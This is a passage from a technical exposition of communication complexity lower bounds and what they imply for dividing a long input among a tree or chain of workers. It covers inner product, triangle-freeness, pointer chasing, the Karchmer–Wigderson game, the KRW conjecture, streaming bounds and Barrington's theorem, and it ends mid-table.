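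The inner product shows how much the choice of partition can matter. Suppose x and y have 500,000 bits each, and a file lists all of x followed by all of y. In a balanced binary tree, x lies below one child of the root and y below the other. The edge to the first child must carry almost 500,000 bits if the tree never errs, and about 250,000 if it may err. Now suppose the file is rearranged so that each of 1,000 leaves receives 500 pairs of corresponding bits from x and y. Each leaf sends one bit indicating whether the number of pairs in which both bits are 1 is odd. The nodes above combine these bits, and every message in the tree is one bit long.

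Rearranging the file only works if someone knows which bits belong together before cutting it. Hromkovic gives a set of questions for which no single partition is good enough. Question j is whether two strings of m bits match when one is shifted by j places, wrapping around at the end. With a partition designed for one shift, the question about that shift takes only one bit of communication.

Suppose, though, that the file has to be cut before anyone knows the shift. Under any equal split, one party holds at least half of one string and the other holds at least half of the other string. So at least m²/4 pairs of positions, one from each string, are separated by the cut. Each pair is compared at exactly one of the m shifts, so at some shift at least m/4 of the compared pairs are separated. A protocol that never errs needs at least m/4 bits to answer the question for that shift.

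Parties who accept a small chance of error can test for a match using few bits, because they can compare fingerprints. But the same counting works for the inner product at shift j, where fingerprints don't help. If we set all the other bits to 0, the parties still have to compute an inner product of m/4 separated pairs, which takes about m/8 bits even if they accept a small chance of error. For two strings of 500,000 bits, that is about 62,500 bits. If the cut leaves only a third of the input on one side, the figure drops to about 55,500, still far above a message limit of 1,000.

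Someone who learns the shift before cutting the file can cut it so that one-bit messages are enough. So if a tree is used to answer many such questions about one file, it is better to divide the file again for each question than to divide it once and keep the pieces. Hromkovic gives circuit designers similar advice. Two functions can each need little communication under their own best partition while the combined function "either one or the other" needs a lot under every partition, so it may be better to build two circuits than one.

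### Problems that are hard under every equal split

A counting argument shows that for almost all functions, no choice of partition helps. Suppose the input has 2n bits and each party holds n of them, so the table for f has 2^n rows and columns. A deterministic protocol of n − 2 bits cuts the table into at most 2^(n−2) rectangles, so at least one rectangle has 2^(n+2) or more cells, all with the same value. If we fill the table by tossing coins, the chance that a given rectangle of that size has only one value is at most 2 × 2^(−2^(n+2)).

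The table has at most 2^(2^(n+1)) rectangles, and there are at most 2^(2n) ways to split the input equally. Multiplying these counts by the chance for a single rectangle shows that the chance that any split has such a rectangle is at most 2^(2n + 1 − 2^(n+1)). For 20-bit inputs, this is 2^(−2,027). Almost every function therefore needs at least n − 1 bits under every equal split, and Hromkovic uses a finer count to raise this to n. For one party to learn the answer, n bits are always enough, since the other party can send its entire half of the input.

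An uneven split cannot greatly reduce the communication these functions need. Suppose one party has two thirds of a million-bit input. It can first send its surplus of about 166,667 bits to the other, giving them an equal split, and they can still run the protocol for the uneven one. Together, these two steps must take at least 500,000 bits, so the protocol for the uneven split takes at least about 333,000, which is where the figure for the binary tree comes from.

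A typical function of this kind has no description shorter than its table, which has 2^1,000,000 entries for a million-bit input. Nobody would ask a team of workers to compute one, so the more useful question is which natural problems are hard under every partition.

In the triangle problem, the parties must decide whether a graph contains three vertices that are all joined to each other. The input has one bit for each pair of vertices, set to 1 if an edge joins them. Papadimitriou and Sipser proved that under every equal split of these bits, the parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the input.

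Jukna and Schnitger's proof, in *On Multi-Partition Communication Complexity of Triangle-Freeness*, colours each possible edge red if Alice holds its bit and blue if Bob does. Their main lemma is that for any colouring with equally many red and blue edges, a graph on m vertices has a set of at least cm² possible triangles, for some constant c, in which each triangle has edges of both colours and edges from different triangles never form a new triangle. In Hromkovic's version of the proof, each triangle in the set has a red edge and a blue edge that belong to it alone, and its third edge is always present. The graph then contains a triangle exactly when some triangle in the set has both its own red edge and its own blue edge present. This is the disjointness problem with one element per triangle, so Alice and Bob need a number of bits proportional to m², even if they may err.

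Hromkovic points out that the constant in this proof is extremely small. The bound is the input length divided by 8 × 10^10. For a million-bit input it is far below one bit, and it reaches 1,000 bits only for graphs with more than 12 million vertices. The theorem shows that the communication required grows at least linearly with input length, but it doesn't rule out short messages for graphs of ordinary size.

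Jukna and Schnitger extended the lemma to exponentially many colourings at once. Recognising triangle-free graphs remains hard even if someone who has seen the whole graph gives the parties a hint and chooses one of exponentially many partitions for them, as long as the length of the hint counts as communication.

Another natural problem is connectivity, deciding whether every vertex of a graph can be reached from every other. Hajnal, Maass and Turán proved in 1988 that its deterministic communication complexity on N vertices is proportional to N log N. Radhakrishnan, Reddy and Venkat (2026) note in *Optimal Two-Round Communication Lower Bound for Graph Connectivity via Pointer Chasing* that the 1988 lower bound holds for arbitrary partitions of the edges. In the original theorem, this covers any division of the possible edges into two equal sets.

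A simple protocol matches this bound up to a constant factor. Ivanyos, Klauck and colleagues (2012) observe in *New bounds on the classical and quantum communication complexity of some graph properties* that the parties only need to know which vertices their own edges connect. Alice can label each vertex with the group it belongs to, and Bob can merge her groups with his. A graph of 1,415 vertices has about a million possible edges, but Alice's message takes only 1,415 labels of 11 bits, or 15,565 bits. A tree can work the same way, with each node merging the groups its children report. Connectivity therefore takes much less communication than a random function on an input of the same length, though 1,000-bit messages may be too short. By the 1988 theorem, no other summary can shorten the messages by more than a constant factor.

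Allowing errors may reduce the communication needed for connectivity, but nobody knows by how much. Zhijun Zhang (2026), in *Settling Nondeterministic Communication Complexity of Graph Connectivity*, proves that randomised protocols with r rounds need at least a constant times (N log N)/r bits. In a tree where each parent asks one question and each child gives one answer, r is 2, so randomness reduces communication by at most a constant factor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had already proved the two-round bound. With unlimited rounds and a fixed chance of error, the best known lower bound is still only proportional to N. These randomised results are also weaker than the 1988 theorem because they apply to the worst division of the edges, which someone choosing the partition might avoid.

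### Parity crosses every cut with one bit

Parity is the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. The answer depends on every bit of the input, but one party only has to send the other a single bit, however the input is divided, as in Yao's example with the sum of two numbers. In a tree, each leaf sends the parity of its fragment and each node above sends the parity of the answers it receives, so even a million-bit input needs no message longer than one bit.

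Parity is one of many problems that a reader with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one pass. Hromkovic shows that if the reader needs only s memory states, then log s bits, rounded up, are enough when Alice has the first half of the input and Bob has the second. Alice sends the state she has reached and Bob carries on from there. Parity has two states, odd and even, so Alice sends one bit. Checking whether exactly half of the bits are 1s requires a running count, which for a million bits needs a message of only 19 bits under every equal split.

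Parity is much more sensitive to what the workers read and report. If one bit is a fair coin toss and nobody reads it, its two possible values are equally likely and give opposite answers, so a tree that reads the other 999,999 bits of a million perfectly is right exactly half the time. For most questions people ask about a long document, missing a millionth of it would hardly matter. For example, reading a random thousand bits is usually enough to tell whether most of the million are 1s, unless the result is close.

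The same problem arises when a worker reads everything but summarises it loosely. Suppose a leaf has 1,000 random bits and reports the number of 1s to the nearest ten. This seven-bit report would be useful for many purposes, but it tells the parent almost nothing about whether the number is odd, which a one-bit report of the parity would settle. A higher message limit wouldn't correct the failure, because it comes from the choice of summary, as it did when the two people with connector types exchanged probabilities.

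### How small errors build up

Parity also turns small error rates at the leaves into large ones at the root. Suppose there are m leaves, each reports the wrong parity with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two wrong reports cancel out, so the final answer is right whenever the number of wrong reports is even. To find the probability of this, write +1 for each right report and −1 for each wrong one. Their product is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

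The average value of each number is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the average of the whole product is (1 − 2p)^m. This is also the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. Since those two probabilities add up to 1,

P(right) = ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^m.

If 100 leaves are each wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is right with probability (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or about 57%. All 100 leaves are right only 37% of the time, and the other 20 percentage points come from errors that cancel. If the 99 nodes that combine the answers in a binary tree also send the wrong bit 1% of the time, the final answer is right only about 51% of the time. With 1,000 leaves, the answer is in practice indistinguishable from a coin toss, even if the combining nodes are perfect. For the final answer to be right 99% of the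 time, each of those 1,000 leaves could be wrong only about once in 100,000 reports.

Repetition helps if the errors are independent. If three workers read each fragment and the majority decides, a leaf's error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the answer for 100 leaves is right 97% of the time. With five workers per fragment, it is right 99.9% of the time. Adding workers doesn't help if they all misread a fragment in the same way.

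The formula also assumes that errors at different leaves are independent. Suppose instead that all the leaves are wrong together in 1% of cases and all right in the rest. With 100 leaves, the errors cancel and the final answer is always right, but with 101 leaves it is wrong 1% of the time. The error rate of single leaves is therefore not enough to predict how often the whole tree will be right.

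### Parity of subproblems that straddle the cut

The inner product is also a parity, yet computing it can require hundreds of thousands of bits of communication. In the parity of raw bits, each worker already knows the values it contributes. In the inner product, each value depends on one bit of x and one bit of y, so when x and y are held apart, no worker can compute even one value alone.

Ivanyos and colleagues describe a graph in which both situations can occur. It has two rows of n vertices, and edges join each column to the next, with the last column joined back to the first. If bit i of a string z is 0, the edges after column i run straight along the two rows. If it is 1, they cross to the opposite row. The graph is therefore a single connected loop when z has an odd number of 1s, and two separate loops when the number is even.

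If Alice has the edges for some of the columns and Bob has the rest, she can count her crossings and send one bit. Ivanyos and colleagues change the construction so that neither party alone can tell whether the rows cross. They replace each edge with a small group of vertices and edges, some held by Alice and some by Bob, so that the rows cross after column i only if Alice's bit x_i and Bob's bit y_i are both 1. The new graph has 10n vertices, and deciding whether it is connected gives the inner product of x and y. By the discrepancy bound, computing the inner product takes about n/2 bits of communication, even if the parties are allowed to make errors.

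The communication needed to combine many answers by parity in a tree therefore depends on whether each subproblem fits inside one leaf. A leaf that can solve its subproblem alone sends one bit, however hard the subproblem was to compute. If the subproblems are split across the cut, the number of bits needed can grow in proportion to the number of subproblems, as it does for the inner product. For example, a thousand contracts that each fit on one leaf need a thousand one-bit reports. But if each contract's clauses are on one side of the tree and its definitions are on the other, the workers may have to send much of the text across.

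## Problems that force many rounds or deep trees, from 1984

A definition in a contract may refer to a clause that relies on another definition. If the clauses are on one side of a tree and the definitions are on the other, nobody can ask for the second definition until someone has read the clause that mentions it. The messages may be short, but the workers have to send them one after another. Communication complexity gives lower bounds on how many rounds of conversation, or levels of a circuit, such a sequence needs.

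### Pointer chasing

In pointer chasing, two parties follow a chain of references that alternates between their inputs. Suppose Alice holds n clauses, each naming one definition, and Bob holds n definitions, each naming one clause. Starting from clause 0, they follow k references, and both want to know whether the last number they reach is odd. With n = 8, their tables might look like this.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
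|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: this clause names definition | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bob: this definition names clause | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

A chain of four steps goes from clause 0 to definition 5, then to clause 2, definition 7 and finally clause 5, so the answer is "odd". Alice sends 5, Bob sends 2, Alice sends 7, and Bob replies "odd". Each number takes three bits and the reply takes one, for a total of ten. In general, k rounds and at most k log n bits are enough (logarithms are to base 2). With 2^20 (about a million) entries in each table, a four-step chain takes 61 bits.

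Now suppose they have only three rounds. Alice again sends 5. Bob replies with 2, but he also sends one bit for every definition he holds, indicating whether it refers to an odd-numbered clause. Alice sees that clause 2 refers to definition 7, finds Bob's bit for definition 7 and announces the answer. With 2^20 entries, this takes more than a million bits.

Duris, Galil and Schnitger proved in 1984 that for every k, some problems take exponentially more bits in k − 1 rounds than in k. Nisan and Wigderson later showed that for pointer chasing, deterministic protocols need at least a constant times (n − k log n) bits in k − 1 rounds if Alice speaks first. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) gives a simpler proof that they need at least n/8 bits for a chain of any length. For the four-step chain with 2^20 entries, three rounds therefore take at least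 131,072 bits, compared with 61 for four rounds.

The proof uses round elimination, which removes one message at a time. Suppose a three-round protocol for the four-step chain uses too few bits. When Alice sends her first message, she knows which definition comes first, but not which of her other clauses will matter. A short message can settle only a few of those clauses, so we can choose a message that leaves the rest almost completely open. We can also choose the first definition so that Bob's entry for it is still open. If we keep only the inputs that fit these choices, Alice's first message is always the same, so the parties can skip it. This leaves a two-round protocol, with Bob speaking first, for the last three steps of the chain.

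Repeating the argument removes Bob's message and then Alice's last one, leaving the parties with one step to follow and no messages. The entry they need can still be odd or even, so they can't both know the answer, and the original protocol can't exist.

When the chain is long, a randomised protocol can save a round using fewer bits. Suppose there are 2^20 entries and 1,000 steps. The parties use shared coins to choose 6,300 of Alice's clauses, and Alice's first message lists the definitions that those clauses name, which takes 126,000 bits. They then follow the chain as before. It visits about 500 of Alice's clauses, so with probability about 95% it reaches one on the list. Bob already knows which definition that clause names, so he can take the next two steps without waiting for Alice. If the chain returns to a clause it has already visited, the parties know that it has entered a loop and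 can work out the rest. Following the chain adds at most 20,000 bits, so the total is about 146,000, compared with more than a million when Bob sends a bit for every definition.

Nisan and Wigderson's protocol of this kind uses on the order of (n/k + k) log n bits. Their lower bound for randomised protocols was only about n/k² − k log n. Yehudayoff raised it to about n/k − k log n in 2020, and *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) removed the subtracted term, which had made the bound useless for long chains. Speaking in the wrong order has a similar effect. In k rounds, k log n bits are enough if Alice starts, but if Bob starts, the parties need about n/k bits even with randomness, according to *On rounds in quantum communication*.

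Allowing more than k rounds reduces communication very little. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) shows that even randomised protocols with no limit on rounds need on the order of k log(n/k) bits, close to the k log n that the obvious protocol uses.

### When the next subquestion depends on the last answer

Suppose the branch of a tree below some edge holds the definitions, and the rest of the tree, including the root, holds the clauses. With one question and one answer across that edge, the workers can follow three steps. The side with the root asks about definition 5, gets the answer "clause 2", and can then read clause 2 itself. For a fourth step, it needs either a second question or a much longer first answer.

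With about a million entries in each table, a single question and answer must carry at least 131,071 bits to settle the four-step chain. (The bound of 131,072 includes a final bit for telling the other side the result.) With two questions and two answers, 61 bits are enough. A root can avoid waiting by asking every possible second question at once, but then it must receive an answer to each of them. When questions depend on earlier answers, allowing one more exchange can help far more than raising the message limit.

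The time needed grows with the length of the chain. To follow 1,000 steps with short messages, the two sides have to take turns about 1,000 times, however many workers each side has. Putting linked clauses and definitions on the same side would avoid the delay, but someone would need to know the links before dividing the contract. Questions that require following several links through a document divided among agents have the same structure.

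### The Karchmer–Wigderson theorem

Conversations can also determine how many levels a circuit needs. A formula here is a tree of two-input AND and OR gates, where each leaf holds one input bit or its negation. Its depth is the largest number of gates between a leaf and the output. A formula is an extreme kind of factored computation, in which the fragments and messages are one bit long and each node computes only one AND or OR. However, the same input bit can appear at any number of leaves.

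In 1990, Karchmer and Wigderson related the depth of formulas to a game for two parties. Alice gets an input x for which f(x) = 1, and Bob gets an input y for which f(y) = 0. Since the function gives different values, x and y must differ somewhere, and the parties have to agree on a position i where x_i ≠ y_i. Each party has a complete input here, whereas in the earlier problems each had part of a single input. Their theorem is

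depth(f) = the number of bits needed to find such a position,

where depth(f) is the smallest depth of any formula for f, and the number of bits is for deterministic protocols in the worst case.

To turn a formula into a protocol, the parties start at the output gate, which is 1 on x and 0 on y. If it is an OR gate, both of its inputs are 0 on y and at least one is 1 on x. Alice picks one that is 1 on x, sends Bob one bit to tell him which, and they move to that input. If it is an AND gate, both of its inputs are 1 on x, and Bob picks one that is 0 on y and tells Alice in the same way. Every gate or leaf they reach is therefore 1 on x and 0 on y. When they reach a leaf, x and y must differ in the input bit there. They have sent one bit for each gate on the path.

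To turn a protocol into a formula, we draw the protocol as a tree that branches whenever someone sends a bit, with an OR gate wherever Alice speaks and an AND gate wherever Bob speaks. The inputs that lead to a given leaf form a rectangle, and all of Alice's strings in it differ from all of Bob's at the position i that the parties announce. Alice's strings therefore all have the same value at i, and Bob's all have the opposite value. We label the leaf with bit i or its negation, whichever is 1 on Alice's strings and 0 on Bob's. Further up the tree, each OR gate combines the two groups of inputs that Alice's bit separated, and each AND gate does the same for Bob's. The whole formula is 1 on every x that Alice might hold and 0 on every y that Bob might hold, so it computes f.

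### Parity in a formula

For parity, Alice holds a string with an odd number of 1s and Bob holds one with an even number. Alice tells Bob the parity of the left half of her string, and Bob replies with the parity of the left half of his. If these parities differ, the strings differ somewhere in the left half. If they are the same, the right halves must have different parities, because the whole strings do. Either way, exchanging two bits halves the range, and the parties repeat this until one position remains.

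Suppose x is 10110101, which has five 1s, and y is 10010011, which has four. The left halves are 1011 and 1001, with three 1s and two, so the parties continue there. The left parts of these halves are both 10, so the parties move to the right parts, 11 and 01. The first bits of these differ, so the answer is position 3. The parties exchange six bits to find it. When n is a power of 2, the protocol takes 2 log n bits on strings of length n, so parity has a formula of depth 2 log n, which is 40 levels for about a million bits.

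A formula of depth 2 log n has at most n² leaves. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that a formula for parity needs at least n², and the game gives a short proof. There are 2^(n−1) strings with an odd number of 1s, and each has n partners that differ from it in exactly one position, so there are n · 2^(n−1) such pairs. Suppose a leaf of the protocol is labeled with position i and covers the rectangle formed by a set A of Alice's strings and a set B of Bob's. Every string in A differs from every string in B at position i, so each string in A has at most one partner in B, and vice versa. The rectangle therefore contains at most √(|A||B|) of the pairs.

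If there are L leaves, their rectangles cover the table exactly once, so the products |A||B| add up to 2^(2n−2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rectangles together contain at most √L · 2^(n−1) pairs. They must contain all n · 2^(n−1) pairs, so √L is at least n and L is at least n². The depth is therefore at least 2 log n, so the halving protocol is optimal when n is a power of 2.

For 1,024 bits, a formula for parity therefore needs more than a million leaves and reads each bit 1,024 times on average. A tree whose nodes can compute the parity of two bits needs only 1,024 leaves and ten levels. AND and OR gates need two levels to compute the parity of two bits, and they use each input twice. Messages in both trees are one bit long, so much of the formula's size comes from the limits on what its nodes can compute.

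### Shallow trees with many children

Gates with more inputs can reduce the number of levels. *On Top-Down and Local Lower Bounds for AC0 Circuits* (Kardeş and Rossman, 2026) gives a version of the Karchmer–Wigderson theorem for such gates. A formula with d alternating layers of OR and AND gates, each with at most m inputs, exists exactly when the parties can win the game in d rounds with at most m possible messages per round.

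To get a three-layer formula for the parity of a million bits, Alice can divide her string into 1,000 blocks and send the parity of each. Bob names a block whose parity is different in his string and sends his 1,000 bits for it, and Alice replies with a position in the block where their bits differ. The longest message has about 1,010 bits, so the formula needs gates with up to 2^1,010 inputs. With seven layers, the parties can split the string into ten blocks, then split the chosen block into ten, and so on. The longest message is then 14 bits, and no gate needs more than 16,384 inputs.

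This method gives circuits of depth d and size about 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)), ignoring constants in the exponent. Håstad proved in 1986 that parity needs circuits of that size at every fixed depth. The proof sets most of the input bits at random, which probably makes the gates nearest the leaves so simple that two layers can merge into one. The remaining bits still form a parity problem. After enough layers have merged, the circuit is an OR of ANDs that each check only a few bits, and such a circuit can't compute parity.

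*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this bound with explicit constants, which are much weaker than the general form suggests. For three regular layers, its formula guarantees a size of only 2^8, or 256, on a million bits and 2^263 on a billion bits. The theorem rules out small circuits of constant depth for very long inputs, but its proven constants give only a weak bound for inputs of ordinary length.

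The game suggests another way to prove Håstad's bound, which is to start at the output gate and follow the messages down. Kardeş and Rossman note that earlier proofs of this kind reached only depth four for circuits that allow negations. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (Korten, 2026) extended the method to every constant depth. Korten first obtained an exponent of n^(3^(−d)) and then one of about n^(1/(2d−2)). Korten also identified a combinatorial conjecture that would raise the exponent to the optimal n^(1/(d−1)), and an AI system proved it with some high-level human direction. For a million bits and three layers, leaving out constants, the three exponents are about 1.7, 32 and 1,000.

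In 2026, researchers also proved bounds stronger than Håstad's for functions other than parity. An OpenAI paper gave an explicit function that, for every constant c, needs more than 2^(c√n) gates in a three-layer circuit once n is large enough. Chukhin then proved stronger bounds at every fixed depth of three or more, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) improved them again. Nobody can do the same for parity, because the block method already matches Håstad's bound.

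These bounds don't apply to trees of people or language models, which can do more than AND and OR. A much simpler bound does. If every node has at most k children, a tree with d levels below the root has at most k^d leaves. If the answer depends on all n fragments and each leaf reads one, k^d must be at least n, so

d ≥ log_k n.

With a million fragments, a tree needs at least six levels if each node has ten children, and two if each node has 1,000. If the nodes can count, they can compute parity at this minimum depth with one-bit messages.

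### Why stronger depth bounds are missing

Counting arguments show that almost every function of n bits needs circuits of exponential size, and therefore depth proportional to n. But nobody has proved that an explicit, efficiently computable function needs depth greater than a constant times log n. *KRW Composition Theorems via Lifting* (de Rezende, Meir and colleagues, 2021) explains that the best known lower bound is about 3 log n. Håstad proved it in 1998, and later work has improved only the smaller terms. Proving a bound that grows faster than log n for such a function would separate P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, from NC¹, the problems that have formulas of logarithmic depth.

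The 3 log n bound comes from Andreev's function. Half of its input, n bits, is a table that gives the value of some function f on every string of log n bits. The other n bits are arranged in log n rows. To evaluate Andreev's function, we find the parity of each row and look up the resulting string in the table. The hardest choices of f need a formula with about n/log log n leaves, and by Khrapchenko's bound each row's parity needs about (n/log n)² leaves. If we replace every leaf of the formula for f with a formula for the parity of a row, the resulting formula has nearly n³ leaves, the product of these two numbers. Håstad's theorem, with later improvements by Tal, shows that no formula for Andreev's function is much smaller.

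The same method can't prove a bound beyond n³. It again sets most of the input bits at random and measures how much the formula shrinks. If a fraction p of the bits remain free, the formula shrinks to about p² times its original size. Parity shrinks by this factor, since its smallest formula goes from about n² leaves to about (pn)², so greater shrinkage can't be proved for formulas in general. *Break the cubic barrier for de Morgan formulas* records no larger bound for any explicit function as of August 2026. In November, Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) still gave the record as about n³ in *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One*.

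Monotone formulas, which have no negations, are much better understood. In the monotone version of the game, the parties must find a position where x has a 1 and y has a 0. For example, Alice may have a network with a path from s to t, while Bob has a network with no such path, and they must find a link that is in her network but not in his. Alice names the middle point of her path, and Bob says whether s can reach that point in his network. If it can, they repeat this on the second half of the path, and otherwise on the first half. They eventually reach a single link whose start is reachable from s in Bob's network and whose end is not, so his network lacks that link.

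For 1,024 points, this takes about ten steps of 11 bits each. For n points, the number of bits is proportional to (log n)². Karchmer and Wigderson proved that no protocol for the monotone game improves on this by more than a constant factor, so monotone formulas for the problem need depth proportional to (log n)². If a formula may use negations, the parties can finish at any position where the networks differ, including a link that only Bob has. Nobody has ruled out a much shorter conversation in that case.

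### The KRW conjecture

Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson proposed a way to prove stronger depth bounds by combining small functions into a large one. Their composition f ⋄ g takes an input with m rows of n bits, applies g to every row, and then applies f to the m results. Andreev's function does this with parity as g. We can always compute f ⋄ g with a depth of depth(f) + depth(g), by putting formulas for g below a formula for f. The KRW conjecture is that this is roughly optimal:

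depth(f ⋄ g) ≈ depth(f) + depth(g).

A bound of this form would add up over many compositions. A counting argument shows that some functions of 20 bits need depth at least 17. Nesting one of these functions five levels deep gives a function of 20^5, or 3.2 million, input bits. We can make it explicit by supplying the 20-bit function's table of about a million bits as part of the input, as Andreev did. If the depths add up, the result would need depth at least 85, while log n is about 22. With larger functions nested more deeply, the ratio of depth to log n would grow without limit.

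In the Karchmer–Wigderson game for f ⋄ g, Alice and Bob each have a grid of bits and must find a cell where the grids differ. The obvious protocol first uses the game for f to find a row on which g gives different values, then uses the game for g to find a differing cell in that row. The conjecture is that the parties can't do much better by working on many rows at once. De Rezende and colleagues explain that earlier researchers had proved this for every f when g is parity. It also holds for every f when the inner game is the universal relation, in which the parties have any two different strings and must find a position where the strings differ. De Rezende and colleagues proved the monotone version for many more choices of g, including the path problem above.

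The main difficulty is that the parties don't have to commit to a row at the start and may discover during the conversation that some rows are easier than others. Chukhin and colleagues studied this freedom in a simpler problem, where the parties receive k different instances and need to solve any one of them. They proved that the choice saves at most a constant times (log k + log n) bits, where n is the length of each party's input in an instance. The earlier general bound allowed the number of bits needed to fall to about its square root. For example, suppose there are 1,000 instances, each party's input in an instance is about 10,000 bits long, and solving a single instance without a choice takes 10,000 bits of communication. Leaving out constants, the earlier bound allowed the communication to fall to 100 bits, while the new theorem allows savings of only a few dozen bits.

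Their proof for formulas and two instances is short. Suppose a formula H takes two different inputs with the same value under f and returns that value. If the values differ, H can return anything. A halving argument shows that we can choose at most n inputs v with f(v) = 1 so that, for every x with f(x) = 0, H returns 0 on the pair (x, v) for at least one chosen v. (If this fails, the same argument works with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged.) To compute f(x), we check for every chosen v whether x = v or H returns 1 on (x, v). f(x) is 1 exactly when every check succeeds. Combining the checks adds only about log n levels, so H can't be much shallower than the shallowest formula for f.

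Chukhin and colleagues also proved a nearly exact composition bound when the outer game is the universal relation on m bits and g is almost any function of n bits. For m up to n², the parties need at least m + n bits, minus a constant times log n, while Wu's 2023 bound could fall about √m bits short of m + n. The new result falls short of the full conjecture, which replaces the universal relation with the game for a function f and must cover the particular g that a proof uses.

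Chukhin and colleagues also ruled out one version of a plan by Dinur and Meir. After m bits of conversation, the parties may have narrowed the possible inputs to a fraction of about 2^(−m). Dinur and Meir hoped to show that for every g, there is a suitable starting collection of inputs for which the game stays almost as hard on any subset containing roughly that fraction. Chukhin and colleagues constructed functions for which the game needs about m/2 fewer bits on some such subset. In their examples, n is exponential in m, so the plan could still work if it allowed an extra loss proportional to log n, or if n were at most a fixed power of m.

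Other lower bounds improved in 2026, but none gives an explicit function that needs more than logarithmic depth. For circuits in which gates can share results, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reports that Mishra and Santhanam raised the size bound from about 3.1n to 3.5n gates. An OpenAI paper of November 2026 then proved that a type of network needs more than linear size to decide whether all the items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) proved in Lean the step that extends this bound to ordinary circuits with two-input gates. A lower bound of s on size implies a lower bound of only about log s on depth, so a polynomial size bound can't give more than a constant times log n levels.

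Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, also from November 2026, gives a bound larger than any polynomial. It shows that circuits that add and multiply need size at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c, to compute the permanent, a sum of products of entries in an n-by-n table. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not carry over to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, because circuits limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker.

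## Small messages with rereading or overlapping views, 1983–2026

A communication lower bound applies to the total number of bits that cross a cut, not the length of any one message. Workers can therefore solve hard problems with very short messages if they send enough of them, which usually means reading the input many times. Giving the same fragment to several workers can also keep messages short, because fewer subproblems are split across a cut.

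### Relays and data streams

In a relay, readers go through a document in order. Each one reads a fragment and the previous reader's s bits of notes, then writes s bits for the next reader. After the last reader, the notes can go back to the first for another pass. Ought has tried relays with programmers.

To bound a relay with p passes, we give Alice the readers of the first part of the document and Bob the rest. The notes cross from Alice to Bob once in every pass, and they return to Alice before every pass except the first. That makes 2p − 1 crossings of s bits each, so by the same argument as for one edge of a tree,

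(2p − 1) × s ≥ D(f) − 1.

Up to a constant factor, p × s must be at least the communication complexity D(f), or R(f) if the readers may err. The bound holds even if the readers remember earlier passes, because Alice and Bob can each remember everything on their own side.

Computer scientists apply this argument to streaming algorithms, which process data too large to store, such as the traffic through a router. The algorithm's memory corresponds to the notes. Du, Mitzenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Separating k-Player from t-Player One-Way Communication, with Applications to Data Streams*, write that almost all known lower bounds on the memory of such algorithms come from communication complexity or can be restated in terms of it.

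In 1996, Alon, Matias and Szegedy applied the method to measuring how often items repeat in a stream. One such measure is the number of times the most common of n possible items appears. Alice writes her set as the first half of a stream, and Bob writes his as the second half. If the sets are disjoint, no item appears more than once, but if they overlap, some item appears twice. A relay that can tell these cases apart solves disjointness, so p × s must be at least a constant times n, even if the relay may err.

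With a million possible items and no errors allowed, a single pass needs a million bits of notes. If the notes have only 1,000 bits, the relay needs at least 501 passes. About 1,000 passes are enough, because the readers can track a different thousand items in each pass, using one bit per item to record whether it has appeared.

Splitting a stream between two players may not reveal how hard a streaming problem is. Alon, Matias and Szegedy also studied the sum of the items' counts, each raised to some power. In a stream of a million different items, a single item that appears twice hardly changes the sum of the cubes, but one that appears 100 times doubles it. We can therefore divide the stream among k players, each holding a set of items, where either no sets overlap or exactly one item is in every set and the sets share nothing else. Du and colleagues note that telling these cases apart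 takes on the order of n/k bits, even if the players share a blackboard and speak many times. But if we divide the same sets among fewer than k players, someone gets two of them and can tell the cases apart alone by checking whether those two overlap.

In one pass, k players send at most k notes of s bits, so s must be at least on the order of n/k². When n is a million, k is about 100 for cubes, and the bound is about 100 bits, ignoring constants. For fourth powers, an item needs only about 32 appearances to double the sum, so k is about 32 and the bound rises to about 1,000 bits. For squares, k is 1,000 and the bound is trivial. Alon, Matias and Szegedy in fact found a way to estimate the sum of squares with notes of only about log n bits.

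The gap between two players and many depends on correlations between the sets. Du and colleagues show that analyzing the two-player case is enough to determine how long the notes must be, up to a logarithmic term, when the notes are deterministic and the function is defined on every input and ignores the order of the fragments. If m bits from Alice are enough for Bob wherever the stream is cut, a relay can also work with notes of about m bits. Each reader invents any earlier text that would have produced the note they received, adds their own fragment, and writes the note Alice would write for the combined text. The invented text leads to the same answer as the real one, whatever comes next.

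### Barrington's theorem

Readers who pass very short notes can compute much more if they can return to the input bits in any order. In 1986, Barrington proved that a chain of readers who pass on one of only five states can compute everything a formula of logarithmic depth can. *Overlays and Limited Memory Communication Mode(l)s* (Papakonstantinou, Scheder and Song, 2013) defines such a chain as a list of instructions, called a width-5 branching program. Each instruction names an input bit and gives two rules for changing the state, one for 0 and one for 1.

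In Barrington's construction, every rule is a permutation of the five states. A list of instructions represents a function f with a cycle α through all five states if running the list moves every state one step along α when f is 1 and leaves every state in place when f is 0. One instruction is enough to represent a single input bit.

To compute the AND of f and g, we take a list that represents f with the permutation α, 1→2→3→4→5→1, and a list that represents g with the permutation β, 1→3→5→4→2→1. We run the first list, then the second, then a version of the first that moves states backwards along α, and finally a version of the second that moves them backwards along β. If f is 0, both runs of its list do nothing, and the two runs for g cancel. The same holds with f and g swapped. If both are 1, the four moves don't cancel, because applying α and β in a different order gives a different result.

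| Starting state | After α | After β | After α backwards | After β backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
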